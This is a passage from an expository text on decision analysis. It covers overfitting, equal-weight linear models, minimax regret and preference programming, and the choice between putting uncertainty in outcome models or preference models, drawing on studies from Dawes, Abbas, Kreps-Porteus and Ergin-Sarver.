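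*Overfitting* is a different problem. It means fitting a flexible model to a random mistake as if it were part of someone's preferences. Suppose the exponential function is right, so that 25%, 50% and 75% chances of earning 100 are worth 17, 38 and 64 to the firm, but the firm mistakenly says the 50% chance is worth 48 instead of 38. An analyst who lets the utility curve bend freely can fit all three answers exactly by giving 17, 48 and 64 utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Her curve implies that an even chance of 17 or 64 is worth 48, but the firm dislikes risk, so it should value that gamble at less than its mean of 40.5.

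The correct value is about 38. An exponential function fitted to the same three answers would have missed each of them by 3 to 6, but it would have predicted about 39 for the new lottery. The more flexible curve therefore predicts the new answer worse, even though it fits the old ones better.

Analysts guard against overfitting by testing a model on answers they didn't use to fit it. This can expose the firm's mistake, but it doesn't help with identification if all the answers involve the same prizes, because the exponential and power functions would both pass the test.

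Dias, Oliveira and Sarabando, in *Choice-based preference disaggregation concerning vehicle technologies*, ran into both problems when they interviewed 128 potential car buyers in Portugal. Each person repeatedly chose one of three vehicles, and the researchers looked for an additive value function that reproduced the choices with the least error. Often, many functions fitted equally well. For one buyer, two clearly different sets of curves for cost, range, mileage and emissions reproduced every choice. Other buyers frequently contradicted themselves, so no value function could match all their answers.

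The researchers then restricted the curves to a few typical shapes: straight lines, curves that bend one way, and S-shapes. This didn't generally increase the error, so the extra freedom had helped very little. They also tried choosing, from the best-fitting functions, one in which no curve was too flat. This spread the importance more evenly across the attributes, and the resulting functions agreed better with the preferences people expressed in a separate, more careful interview. The original choices gave no reason to prefer those functions, so the improvement came from an assumption the researchers had added.

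### Predicting a new group of people

A forecaster often has data on one group of people and wants to predict the choices of another. Andrews and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on the 44 groups mentioned above, which came from 14 papers. When they fitted and tested each method within a single group, the random forest and another flexible algorithm predicted slightly better than both expected utility and prospect theory in 38 groups.

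The order changed when they fitted a method to one group and tested it on another. They divided each error by the smallest error that any of their methods achieved when fitted directly to the new group. For prospect theory, 90% of these ratios lay between 1.02 and 2.62, and for the random forest, between 1.02 and 6.42. The forest sometimes did as well as prospect theory, but its bad predictions were much worse.

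Andrews and colleagues doubt that overfitting to quirks of the first group fully explains the forest's result, partly because prospect theory is also very flexible. They also repeated the test on samples from 30 countries where participants had valued almost exactly the same lotteries. This time the methods had nearly identical ranges of error, even though the people still differed between countries.

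The forest does badly mainly when the new lotteries are unlike the old ones. Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with two models fitted to a single answer, that an even chance of $10 or nothing is worth $3. Expected utility and a rule that always predicts $3 both fit it perfectly. A new lottery then pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. Expected utility predicts just under $11 because it uses the new prizes and probabilities, while the other rule still predicts $3.

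A random forest is less crude than that rule, but it also averages answers from its training data, so it can't predict a value above the highest of them. In three of the groups, every lottery had the same pair of prizes. When the forest was trained on one of these groups, its error was on average about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times when it was trained on one of the others. The structure of an economic model is most useful when the data cover only a small part of what the analyst wants to predict.

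The economic models' advantage over the algorithms shrank when Andrews and colleagues fitted the methods to more varied data, from three groups at a time. Among the economic models, versions with more parameters generally lost more accuracy when moved to a new group, compared with what they could achieve if refitted there. One exception was a version with separate curves for gains and losses, which lost less accuracy than the single-parameter expected utility model.

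In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues used far more varied data to build Centaur, a large language model fine-tuned on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. Critics reply that accurate predictions don't show that the model makes choices the way people do. Some replaced the instructions for a few tasks with misleading ones and found that Centaur could still predict what the original participants had chosen. This suggests that it sometimes relies on patterns in the sequence of choices instead of understanding the task. Either way, its parameters don't give an analyst a utility function she could inspect or correct.

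### Detail learned from other people

An analyst with only a few answers from one person can sometimes use other people's preferences to estimate the rest of that person's. Ghaderi and Kadziński (2019), in *Accounting for Structural Patterns in Construction of Value Functions*, do this without assuming a particular shape for the value function. They divide the scale for each attribute into regions and compare the steepness of each person's value function in each region with the group's average. If people who care more than average about the first improvements in a car's range tend to care less than average about later ones, an analyst who knows how much a new buyer values the first improvements can estimate how much that buyer values the later ones.

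In simulations and in data from real decision makers, the method greatly improved predictions for individuals. The gain was larger for predicting a person's whole ranking than for predicting just her top choice, and the gain for rankings was largest when she had given few answers. The method works only if the group shares some pattern, but people don't need to have similar preferences, and differences between them didn't reduce the gain.

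Earlier research can serve the same purpose. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, argues that economists who use prospect theory rarely treat all its parameter values as equally plausible. They expect γ to be well below 1 and the curve for money to be nearly straight. She therefore drew parameter values at random from distributions based on published estimates and used them to predict the Zurich students' valuations of gains, without fitting anything to those valuations.

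On average, prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it achieves when fitted to the data. Expected utility kept 85%, and disappointment aversion, a theory that gives extra weight to results worse than a lottery's certainty equivalent, kept only 3%. (Each figure is a share of that theory's own fitted score, so expected utility's 85% doesn't make it the best predictor.)

Einsiedler found that the formulas alone ruled out little conceivable behaviour, and that adding the published parameter values ruled out most of the rest. With those values included, prospect theory was about as restrictive as disappointment aversion and far more complete. The usual trade-off between flexibility and fit disappeared because the added detail narrowed the expected parameter values. Those expectations can still be wrong for a new setting, and the published values fit the students' valuations of losses less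 well than their valuations of gains.

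## How much detail a good recommendation needs

A forecaster wants a preference model that matches people's choices closely, but an adviser can use a rougher one as long as it recommends an option almost as good as the best. She can judge a simple model by the *value lost* through using it, which is the value of the best option minus the value of the recommended option, both measured by the decision maker's full preferences.

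Suppose a firm is choosing between two sites for an office. Site A scores 0.9 for transport and 0.3 for cost, where a higher cost score means a cheaper site. Site B scores 0.4 and 0.6. If the firm gives transport a weight of w and cost a weight of 1 − w, site A's total is 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) and site B's is 0.4w + 0.6(1 − w), so A is better whenever w is above 0.375. A firm that would rather have the best transport at the highest cost than the worst transport at the lowest cost has a w above 0.5, so it can choose A without working out its exact weight.

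Now suppose the firm can say only that w is between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.3, site B is better by 0.06, and at 0.5, site A is better by 0.10, so choosing A can lose at most 0.06 and choosing B at most 0.10. Under the rule of *minimax regret*, the firm picks the option whose largest possible loss is smallest, which here is A. That 0.06 also limits how much further questions about w are worth. If the gap between the worst and best possible sites is worth $1 million to the firm, finding the exact weight can save it at most $60,000.

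### When to stop adding detail

In *A theory of requisite decision models* (1984), the decision analyst Lawrence Phillips calls a model *requisite* if its form and content are sufficient to solve a particular problem. The analyst builds the model with the people who have the problem, uses their unease about the current results to decide what to develop next, and stops when changing the assumptions gives nobody any new intuitions. In *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* (2025), Phillips adds a second sign that a model is requisite, which is that the person responsible for the decision no longer feels uneasy about the decision.

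Neither sign proves that more detail would leave the choice unchanged. A group can run out of ideas even though a plausible change in the weights would reverse the recommendation. An analyst can test for this directly by calculating how much the inputs would have to change for another option to rank first, as with the weight of 0.375 for the two sites.

A British manufacturer's best-selling product had nearly killed a user, and the managing director feared that the government might ban it. After 11 months of presentations, the board still refused to change the design. Phillips built a decision tree with 50 paths for the company, and the directors disputed several of its probabilities and sums of money. According to *Requisite decision modelling*, his 1982 account of the case, they tried more and more pessimistic assumptions until the old product looked better than the new one. That required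 changing three assumptions at once, and no director believed all three changes, so the board approved the new design at that meeting.

Testing the three changes separately would not have shown where the choice reversed. Stewart warns in *Dealing with Uncertainties in MCDA* (multi-criteria decision analysis) that changing one input at a time can miss the effect of changing several together.

A British government committee on radioactive waste used a much larger model in 2005, with nine ways of storing or disposing of the waste and 26 criteria. Deep disposal came out ahead with the weights of every group the committee had consulted. It stayed ahead when the analysts gave it pessimistic scores and its rival optimistic ones. All nine members then agreed for the first time, including one who had said he would never accept deep disposal. He told Phillips he had changed his mind because the other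 options were worse.

Sometimes a group needs more detail. Phillips asked a group of medical experts to weigh two benefits and six harms of the chemicals that make MRI scans clearer. They couldn't agree on the weights, because these depended on the patient's age and condition. He suggested they consider an average patient. This had worked well when he advised drug regulators, who approve a drug for a whole population. But radiologists choose for one patient at a time, so the experts described eight types of patient and agreed on separate weights for each.

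The groups in these cases reached agreement with fairly simple models, but we can't tell how much value they lost, because nobody knows how the rejected options would have turned out.

### Equal weights

Simple models have done surprisingly well in studies where researchers could check the results. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes an attempt to predict how the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon would rate 111 of its graduate students. The predictors were each student's entrance test score, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous college.

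| Method | Correlation with later faculty ratings |
|---|---|
| Admissions committee's own ratings | 0.19 |
| Weights fitted to half the students, tested on the others | 0.38 |
| Equal weights on the three standardised predictors | 0.48 |

The committee's figure is the least reliable because it covers only 23 students. The other two figures show that the simplest weights predicted better than the fitted ones. Dawes says an analyst needs 15 or 20 observations per predictor before fitted weights become the better choice, because with fewer she is likely to overfit. Half of the Oregon students amounted to about 18 observations per predictor.

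The correlations also give an idea of how well the chosen students would do. Suppose all the scores follow a normal distribution and a department picks the top 10% of students by each method. Those picked with equal weights would later rate about 0.84 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.67 for those picked with the fitted weights and 0.33 for those picked by the committee.

Using equal weights still takes some expert knowledge, because someone has to choose the predictors and know whether a higher value of each is better or worse. Dawes argues that people do this well but are much worse at combining the information afterwards. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the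 recorded features did.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, explains mathematically why equal weights work. If the predictors are standardised and uncorrelated, using the wrong weight for one of them loses a share of the variance equal to the square of the error, so an error of 0.1 loses only 1%. Suppose the true weights are equally likely to be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, and the analyst uses 0.5 for them all. Wainer puts the average loss at 1/96 of the variance per predictor, but he forgot to divide by the width of the range, so the correct figure is 1/48. Three predictors would then lose about 6% between them, which is still modest.

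### Simpler formulas and average results

The additive formula makes stronger assumptions than the multiplicative one, so Stewart tested how much harm it does by simulating decision makers with multiplicative preferences and using an additive model to make recommendations to them. The errors were "generally extremely small" for realistic problems, and much smaller than the errors from drawing each attribute's utility curve too straight. *Simplified approaches for multicriteria decision making under uncertainty* also concludes from simulations that how an analyst combines the attributes matters far less than getting each attribute's curve right.

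A straight-line utility function can lead to a bad choice. In the machine example, it would put the cautious firm's utility for a certain 100 at 0.556 instead of 0.757, so the firm would buy machine B, whose utility is 0.6, and lose 0.157 in utility.

The additive formula can also cause large losses, but only in unusual choices, such as those that depend entirely on whether the good results come together. It treats the matched and mixed coin tosses over profit and injuries as equal, so a firm that gives each goal a weight of 0.6 could lose 0.1 by picking the wrong toss, and a firm that gives each a weight of 0.3 could lose 0.2.

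Stewart found that errors can be substantial when preferences violate preferential independence, as in the choice of an aeroplane that may crash. His simulated decision makers had preferences that followed a textbook formula exactly, so the simulations show how well one formula approximates another, but real preferences may fit neither.

A still simpler model ignores the spread of possible results. Durbach and Stewart (2009), in *Using expected values to simplify decision making under uncertainty*, replaced each attribute's distribution with its mean and put the means into an additive value function. In their simulations, this generally gave acceptable recommendations, even when they changed the shape of the distributions.

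The loss from such a model depends on how large the risks are compared with the firm's risk tolerance. A firm with a tolerance of 1,000 values machine B at about 104, close to its mean of 108, so using the mean still leads to the right purchase. The cautious firm values B at only 69.5, so using the mean would lead it to buy B instead of A and lose 30.5. Durbach and Stewart (2012) compared several simplified models with full utility theory in *A comparison of simplified value function approaches for treating uncertainty*. Their main advice was to avoid errors in assessing the inputs.

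The scale of the inputs also mattered in a study of bank loan officers that Dawes describes. The officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. Libby then built a linear model of each officer's judgments and found that 77% of the officers predicted better than their own models. But some ratios had very uneven distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them and rebuilt the models, 72% of the models beat the officers.

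Simple models also have benefits that aren't counted in the value lost. Katsikopoulos, Durbach and Stewart (2018), in *When should we use simple decision models?*, note that a simple model is easier to follow, which may help people trust it and think about the problem. They recommend weighing these benefits against any loss in performance.

### Rivals with opposite strengths

Rough weights do little harm when options that are good in one respect tend to be good in others, because almost any weights then give a similar ranking. They do much more harm when being good in one respect usually means being bad in another. The table compares totals from weights of 0.7 and 0.3 with totals from equal weights for two standardised attributes.

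| Correlation between the two attributes | Correlation between the two sets of totals |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.93 |
| −0.5 | 0.82 |
| −0.9 | 0.50 |

Wainer tells analysts to make sure their predictors correlate positively before they use equal weights. On an adviser's shortlist, the criteria often correlate negatively. Once she has removed every site that another site beats on both transport and cost, then of any two that remain, one is better on transport and the other on cost. Evidence that equal weights predict well among all applicants or all sites therefore doesn't show that they are safe for choosing from a shortlist.

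The loss from choosing the wrong site depends on how much the sites differ. Suppose one site scores (1, 0) on transport and a second criterion, and another scores (0, 1). With equal weights, they tie at 0.5. If the true weight on transport is 0.7, the first is worth 0.7 and the second 0.3, so the wrong choice loses 0.4. Two sites that score (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52) also tie, but with the same true weight the wrong choice loses only 0.016. An analyst who sees a tie should therefore check whether the options are alike or have different strengths that cancel out, because more questions about the weights are worth asking only in the second case.

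### Recommendations from partial information

*Preference programming* is a family of methods for giving advice when the decision maker has stated only some of her preferences. In *Preference Programming*, Salo and Hämäläinen (2004) explain that she can give a range for a weight, rank the weights, or say that one is at least twice as large as another. Each statement rules out some weights. The analyst then looks for options that do at least as well as a rival for all the remaining weights. This is a version of the dominance described earlier for sets of utility functions.

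An analyst can sometimes recommend an option knowing only how the attribute weights rank. Suppose the first attribute matters at least as much as the second, and the second at least as much as the third. Option X scores (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) and option Y scores (0.5, 0.6, 0.3). Any weights in this order are a weighted average of (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so the analyst needs to check only those three sets. X scores higher than Y with each set, by 0.8 to 0.5 with the first, 0.65 to 0.55 with the second and 0.50 to 0.47 with the third. She can therefore recommend X, even though Y is better on two of the three attributes.

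If no option is best under all the remaining weights, the analyst can ask another question. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, use minimax regret both to recommend an option and to decide whether to keep asking. Their program finds the option whose largest possible loss is smallest, given what the user has said so far. If that loss is too large, the program asks the user to compare two outcomes or answer a question about a gamble, and recalculates.

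For the two office sites, such a question could be whether the firm prefers a site with the best transport and the highest cost, or a gamble with a 40% chance of a site that is best on both and a 60% chance of one that is worst on both. If the firm prefers the certain site, w is above 0.4 and site A is better. If it prefers the gamble, w is between 0.3 and 0.4, and choosing site B loses at most 0.02. Either answer reduces the largest possible loss from 0.06 to 0.02 or less.

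Boutilier and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the next question. One always halves the widest remaining range, which guarantees steady progress but can waste questions on preferences that don't affect the choice. Another focuses on the parts of the utility function that matter for the current recommendation, and it worked much better in their tests.

They can also describe preferences that no multiplicative formula can, such as those in the holiday example. Their utility functions add up scores for small groups of attributes, and an attribute can belong to more than one group. For the holiday, one score covers weather and pool together, and another covers weather and length of stay. Adding scores this way requires the person to be indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities within each group.

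*Preference-robust optimization* also starts from a set of possible preferences, but it rates each option by its lowest value across the set and picks the option with the highest rating. Wu, Haskell and colleagues (2022) explain in *Preference robust optimization with quasi-concave choice functions for multi-attribute prospects* that earlier versions each assumed a particular theory, such as expected utility. Their version assumes only that more of each attribute is better and that a blend of two acceptable options, such as half of each of two investments, is at least as acceptable as the worse of them.

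Wu and colleagues defend this generality with an example of a customer choosing between two mobile phones. She values the first at 1.980 and the second at 1.970, but a standard power formula gives 1.723 and 1.724, which reverses the order. They present this as a failure of expected utility, but they also calculate the customer's own values from an expected utility, using a different curve. The example therefore shows only that the power curve was wrong. Following it would also make little difference to her, since both phones are worth almost 2 to her and the wrong one is worth only 0.01 less.

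### Which worst case

When an analyst has only partial information, her recommendation can depend on which rule she uses. The table shows the results of applying four rules to the office sites, with w between 0.3 and 0.5.

| Rule | Site A | Site B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible loss | 0.06 | 0.10 | A |
| Highest worst value | 0.48 | 0.50 | B |
| Highest best value | 0.60 | 0.54 | A |
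| Highest midpoint of the range of values | 0.54 | 0.52 | A |

The first two rules are both cautious, but they lead to different choices. Minimax regret compares the sites at each weight, while the second rule compares A's value at a weight of 0.3 with B's value at a weight of 0.5, although the firm can't have both weights at once. Salo and Hämäläinen warn that group members may argue for whichever rule favours the option they already like, so they advise groups to agree on a rule in advance.

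A more serious objection is that both cautious rules depend on which preferences the analyst includes in the set. If she had set the upper limit for w at 0.4 instead of 0.5, site B would have been the minimax regret choice. The most extreme preferences in the set have the most influence, even if the decision maker is very unlikely to hold them.

The machine example has the same problem. Suppose the analyst allows any risk tolerance of 100 or more. Machine B is then worth between 69.5 and 108. The firm can lose at most 8 by buying A, which earns a certain 100, and at most 30.5 by buying B, so A is the minimax regret choice. If she instead rules out tolerances below 300, B is worth at least 94.7. The firm can then lose at most 5.3 by buying B, which is less than the 8 it can lose by buying A, so B is the choice. The analyst's limit can therefore determine the purchase even if the firm has said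 nothing about tolerances between 100 and 300.

The recommendation also depends on the scale used to measure the worst case. With tolerances of 100 or more, machine A's lowest utility is 0.556 and machine B's utility is always 0.6, so an analyst who maximizes the worst-case utility chooses B, the risky machine. If the analyst uses certainty equivalents instead, A is worth 100 and B could be worth as little as 69.5, so the analyst chooses A, the safe one.

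Adding a third option can change which of two options minimax regret recommends, even if it doesn't recommend the third. Suppose a third site scores 0.1 for transport and 0.8 for cost. It is the best of the three if w is below about 0.385, which increases the largest possible loss from choosing A. With w between 0.3 and 0.5, the largest possible losses are now 0.11 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.15 for the third site. The recommendation moves from A to B, although their scores haven't changed and the third site ranks last.

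An analyst can reduce these problems by asking more questions, which shrinks the set, or by reporting how far its limits could move before the recommendation changed. She could also give each possible weight a probability and choose the option with the highest expected value, so that unlikely weights would have little influence. But Salo and Hämäläinen point out that finding these probabilities would take a major effort, and one reason for using partial information was to avoid effort. They cite simulations in which rules based on central values usually lost less on average than the other rules, but those simulations assumed that the options were uncorrelated.

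## The case for modelling uncertainty in the outcomes

When a firm can't decide how much weight to give transport in choosing an office, it may be unsure how many employees would quit over a longer commute and what replacing them would cost, rather than unsure of its own preferences. These are facts about the world, and the firm could learn more about them by surveying its staff. Abbas and Cadenbach think this kind of uncertainty belongs in the outcome model, and that the preference model should cover only what the decision maker wants for its own sake.

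### Direct and indirect attributes

A *direct value attribute* is something the decision maker would still care about once all uncertainty was resolved. An indirect attribute, such as market share, matters only because it changes the probabilities of something else. A business that already knew its profit for every future year would have no use for news about its market share.

Abbas and Cadenbach's test asks whether a decision maker would accept a lower profit in exchange for more of an attribute. The question needs careful wording. A company might give up profit this year for market share that will earn more later, and a risk-averse company might give up some average profit for a more reliable product that makes its profits steadier. Both would answer yes, although neither cares about market share or reliability for its own sake. The test works only if "profit" means the profit in every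 year, known with certainty.

The same attribute can be direct for one person and indirect for another. In an example from Abbas, a house buyer cares about total cost, so she is indifferent between two otherwise identical houses with the same total cost, even if one needs more maintenance. Maintenance is then an indirect attribute. But if she would take great pleasure in telling her friends how little maintenance her house needs, it becomes a direct attribute.

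Environmental damage is a direct attribute for a charity that protects the environment. Abbas and Cadenbach consider it indirect for most listed companies, which obey the regulations and care about the damage only as far as it affects costs and sales. They cite a study by Fitzgerald and colleagues in which companies were unwilling to compromise on function, unit cost or launch date to do less damage than the regulations allow. This is evidence of how companies behave, but a company whose owners did care about the environment itself would have to include the damage in its preference model.

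### The argument from expected utility

The case for keeping indirect attributes out of the preference model has two premises and a conclusion:

- In expected utility theory, probabilities only weight the utilities of outcomes, and have no utility of their own.
- An indirect attribute matters only because it changes those probabilities.
- An indirect attribute should therefore change the probabilities in the outcome model, and should not appear in the utility function.

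The premise about expected utility follows from the axioms, so someone who rejects the axioms need not accept it. Some people care about the chances themselves, like a parent who wants two children to have an equal chance of getting a treat. Others care about when they learn the result.

The premise about indirect attributes is true by definition, but perhaps few real attributes fit it perfectly. Someone with a pacemaker cares about its reliability because a failure could kill her, and perhaps also because she worries about it. An analyst can deal with this by making worry part of the outcome. The utility function then covers survival and worry, and reliability stays in the outcome model, where it affects the chances of both.

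Deciding where to stop splitting outcomes is harder. Abbas (2018), in *Preference, Value, and Utility*, requires every outcome to be free of uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know whether she will like her colleagues in a new job should split "new job" into two outcomes, one in which she likes them and one in which she doesn't. A person buying a lottery ticket might split "winning" according to whether her friends would start to care only about her money. Abbas would have her stop splitting once she can picture her life with each outcome clearly enough to decide.

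When the analyst stops adding detail, she will still have left a great deal open, as Savage recognised when he called the situations in decision models "small worlds". Whether an attribute counts as direct therefore depends partly on where she stops. Profit is the standard example of a direct attribute, but most owners want it for what they can buy with it, so an analyst who went further would treat profit as indirect too.

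### What reliability is worth

Suppose an engineer scores designs on profit and on reliability, which she defines as the probability that a machine runs for a year without a breakdown. Raising reliability from 0.90 to 0.99 reduces the chance of a breakdown by 0.09. For a risk-neutral firm, that improvement is worth 9 if a breakdown costs 100 and 90 if it costs 1,000, so no fixed weight on reliability can be right in both cases.

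| Cost of a breakdown | Value of the improvement to a risk-neutral firm | Value to the cautious firm (ρ = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 230 |

The cautious firm from the machine example would pay more for the improvement because it dislikes the risk of a large bill. When the cost of a breakdown rises tenfold, the value of the improvement to this firm rises about sixteenfold, so even a weight proportional to the cost would be wrong.

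A risk-neutral firm could give each product a separate weight equal to the cost of a breakdown. This would give the right answer, but the engineer would first have to find that cost, which is most of the work of building the outcome model. These weights would also fail if two designs were equally reliable but broke down in different ways, since one might need only a cheap spare part while the other might flood the factory.

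Giving reliability its own utility curve causes another problem. Suppose a firm needs one machine. Machines from one supplier have a reliability of 0.95, while those from another have a reliability of 0.90 or 1.00, with equal probability, depending on which factory made them. The chance of a breakdown is 5% with either supplier, so the firm has no reason to prefer either. But if the engineer's curve for reliability flattens towards the top, as a risk-averse curve does, the average utility of 0.90 and 1.00 is lower than the utility of 0.95, and she will recommend the first supplier. This violates the reduction axiom, which requires the firm to care only about the final probabilities.

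A firm buying a thousand machines, all from the same factory, does have a reason to care which supplier it uses, because it can expect about 50 breakdowns with the first and either none or about 100 with the second. An outcome model that counts breakdowns will show this difference, and a risk-averse utility function over money will then rank the first supplier higher. The engineer doesn't need a curve for reliability in either case.

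### One curve over value

Abbas and Cadenbach recommend a *value-based approach* for attributes that contribute to a common measure, usually money. The analyst starts with a model of how the system works, such as how the speed of a tool affects the time it takes to make a part. She then writes a value function V that converts every combination of attributes into money, discounting sums that arrive later. Only after that does she ask about risk, by assessing one utility function over value. For two attributes x and y, the result is

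U(x, y) = U_V(V(x, y)),

where U_V is the utility function over value.

Abbas illustrates the two steps with a buyer who tells her agent that a house is worth $1 million to her. A seller then offers to exchange it for an investment that will pay either $3 million or $100,000, with equal probability. The agent can't decide from the value of the house alone, because he doesn't know how the buyer feels about risk. If she would need at least a 0.7 chance of the $3 million to give up the house, he should refuse. To find this probability, she can consider a guaranteed $1 million and ignore the house's size, view and location, because the $1 million already reflects them.

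This approach doesn't restrict her preferences the way the multiplicative formula does. Any utility function must rank outcomes that are certain in the same order as her value function V, so it must be an increasing function of V. If V is right, some curve U_V will represent her attitude to every lottery.

The earlier example of electrical power, which equals the current squared times the resistance, shows what can happen without a value function. Multiplying separate exponential utility functions for current and resistance ranked one combination above another that gave the same power. The same happens with 2 amps through 1 ohm and 1 amp through 4 ohms, which both give 4 watts.

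An engineer could make these two combinations equal by setting the risk aversion for current at three times the risk aversion for resistance. But the earlier combinations, 2 amps through 2 ohms and 1 amp through 8 ohms, require a ratio of six, so no single ratio works everywhere. Under the value-based approach, the company's utility function is −exp(−γai²R), where i is the current, R is the resistance, a is the price of a unit of power and γ is the company's risk aversion towards money. Choosing γ therefore fixes the company's attitude to risk for both current and resistance.

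### Utility transversality

Matheson and Abbas worked out how the attitudes to risk for different attributes must fit together in *Utility transversality* (2005). They measure risk aversion in the way Pratt did, as minus the second derivative of a utility function divided by its first. Let r(x) be this ratio for attribute x, with the other attributes held fixed, and let b(x) be the same ratio calculated from the value function instead. The risk aversion for x then has two parts:

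r(x) = r(V) × (value of one more unit of x) + b(x)

r(V) is the person's risk aversion towards value. Multiplying it by the value of a unit of x converts it into the units of x. The term b(x) accounts for the fact that value may not rise linearly with x. If each extra unit of x adds more value than the last, b(x) is negative and gambles on x become more attractive.

The same equation holds for y, with the same r(V). Combining the two gives the *utility transversality* relation:

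r(x) − b(x) = t × [r(y) − b(y)],

where t is the number of units of y the person would give up for one more unit of x.

Suppose each watt is worth 1 to the power company and its risk aversion towards money is 0.1. At 2 amps and 1 ohm, an extra amp and an extra ohm are each worth 4 at the margin, so t is 1. Value is proportional to resistance, so b is zero for resistance and the company's risk aversion towards resistance is 0.4. Value rises with the square of the current, so b is −0.5 for current and the company's risk aversion towards current is 0.4 − 0.5, or −0.1. The company therefore dislikes gambles on resistance but slightly likes gambles on current. With resistance fixed at 1 ohm, a certain 2 amps is worth 4, while an even chance of 1 or 3 amps gives a value of 1 or 9. The certainty equivalent of that gamble is about 4.2, so the company should take it despite disliking financial risk.

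An engineer who asked about current and resistance separately might think the company had contradicted itself. The relation lets her check whether the answers are consistent. If the company finds one attribute hard to think about, she can also use the relation to calculate its risk aversion for that attribute from its answers about an easier one.

Matheson and Abbas conclude that once an analyst has specified the value function, "there is only one dimension of risk attitude" left to assess. The analyst then has far fewer questions to ask, but any mistake in the value function affects every risk attitude calculated from it. An engineer can check the formula for electrical power against physics and market prices, but many value functions can't be checked against anything comparable.

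Abbas describes a formula that he and Howard devised for valuing a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. It multiplies four terms, for the thickness of the bread, the peanut butter and the jelly, and for the ratio of peanut butter to jelly. Each term is 1 at the ideal level and falls to 0 when the level is zero or twice the ideal. A sandwich that is ideal except for having 50% too much peanut butter loses a quarter of its value for the thickness and a quarter of what remains for the ratio, so it is worth about 56% of the ideal. The formula gives the same figure for 50% too little peanut butter, although few people's tastes are that symmetrical. Moving reliability or resistance out of the utility function eliminates unnecessary formulas, but attributes that people care about for their own sake still need a formula or a long list of questions.

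### When the choice comes before the news

The case for modelling uncertainty in the outcomes is stronger when people have to act before they learn what has happened. Suppose someone wins a prize worth 1 if she correctly guesses how a coin will land. If she knows the coin will land heads, she guesses heads and wins, so the prospect is worth 1 to her. The same is true if she knows it will land tails. But if the coin is fair and she must guess before it lands, the prospect is worth only 0.5.

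A person might find heads for certain and tails for certain equally good, but much prefer either to an even chance of each. There is nothing irrational about this, but an analyst who recorded only how the coin lands would think that it violated the independence axiom. The axiom implies that if two outcomes are equally good, an even mixture of them must be just as good as either.

The violation disappears when the analyst includes the guess in the model. The outcomes are then a right guess and a wrong guess. If p is the probability of heads, guessing heads has an expected utility of p and guessing tails has an expected utility of 1 − p. The person guessing picks the better option, so the coin is worth the larger of p and 1 − p. That larger value isn't itself an expected utility, because the best guess changes with p.

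Economists call preferences of this kind *induced*, because they come from what the person plans to do. Most preferences about income are induced, since people want income to consume things and must make some spending decisions before they know how much they will earn. Mossin's *A Note on Uncertainty and Preferences in a Temporal Context* (1969) and Spence and Zeckhauser's *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions* (1972) examined how the timing of news affects induced preferences.

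Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, give the example of a possible promotion. Suppose a woman earns 100 this year and has a one-half probability of a promotion that would raise next year's earnings from 100 to 200. She can borrow without interest, and her utility is the sum of the logarithms of the two years' consumption. If she learns the result now, she will consume 150 in each year if she is promoted and 100 if not, a prospect as good as a guaranteed 122.5 a year. If she learns it next year, her best choice is to consume about 116 this year, leaving 184 or 84 for next year. That is as good as a guaranteed 120.1 a year, so early news is worth about 2% of her consumption.

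Now suppose that she can't borrow. She consumes 100 this year whether or not she has heard the news, so with this utility function early news is worth nothing to her. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, developed a theory in which a person may still want early news, and showed that a single utility function over the payoffs can't represent this preference. The formula that Epstein and Zin later used for saving and share prices also allows for this preference.

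An analyst could use a theory like this to put the value of early news into the preference model without finding out what the person does with the news. Kreps and Porteus's *Temporal von Neumann-Morgenstern Induced Preferences* (1979) identifies a limit to this. It shows that preferences about timing can account for someone who wants news early to plan. But induced preferences can also violate independence when all the uncertainty resolves on a single date, which their theory of timing doesn't allow. In the coin example, a taste for early news can't explain why the fair coin is worth less than either certain result, but including the guess in the model can.

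### Hidden actions

Sometimes a person seems to want early news for its own sake only because the analyst has overlooked something she does with it. Ergin and Sarver consider a student who would rather attend school b than school a, but may have to attend a. Her family also has to buy a house near one of the schools. Suppose the utilities are as follows, and the chance of each school is one half:

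| | She attends b | She attends a |
|---|---|---|
| House near b | 1 | 0.1 |
| House near a | 0.7 | 0.5 |

If the family learns about the school first, it will buy a house near it, which gives an average utility of 0.75. If it has to buy first, it will buy near a, because a house there gives 0.6 and a house near b gives 0.55. Learning early therefore raises average utility by 0.15. An analyst who modelled only the schools would see a family paying for news that couldn't change which school the student attended.

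Ergin and Sarver prove that anyone who prefers early news and satisfies their other axioms chooses as if she took an unseen action after hearing the early news and before hearing the rest. Kreps and Porteus's preferences for early news are the special case in which the action never changes how she ranks the things she might receive. In the coin example, the action is the guess, and it changes the ranking because someone who has guessed heads wants the coin to land heads.

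Finding the real action is useful in practice because different actions call for different remedies. If students want early news because of housing, the authorities can help by running the same admissions process earlier. But a student may want to know which schools are open to her because comparing them takes effort, which is wasted if she can get into only one. An earlier date wouldn't help her, since she would still have to rank the schools before finding out. She would benefit if students submitted their rankings in turn, so that she could learn what others had chosen before ranking the schools herself. The authorities couldn't work out which change to make from a preference model that recorded only a taste for early news.

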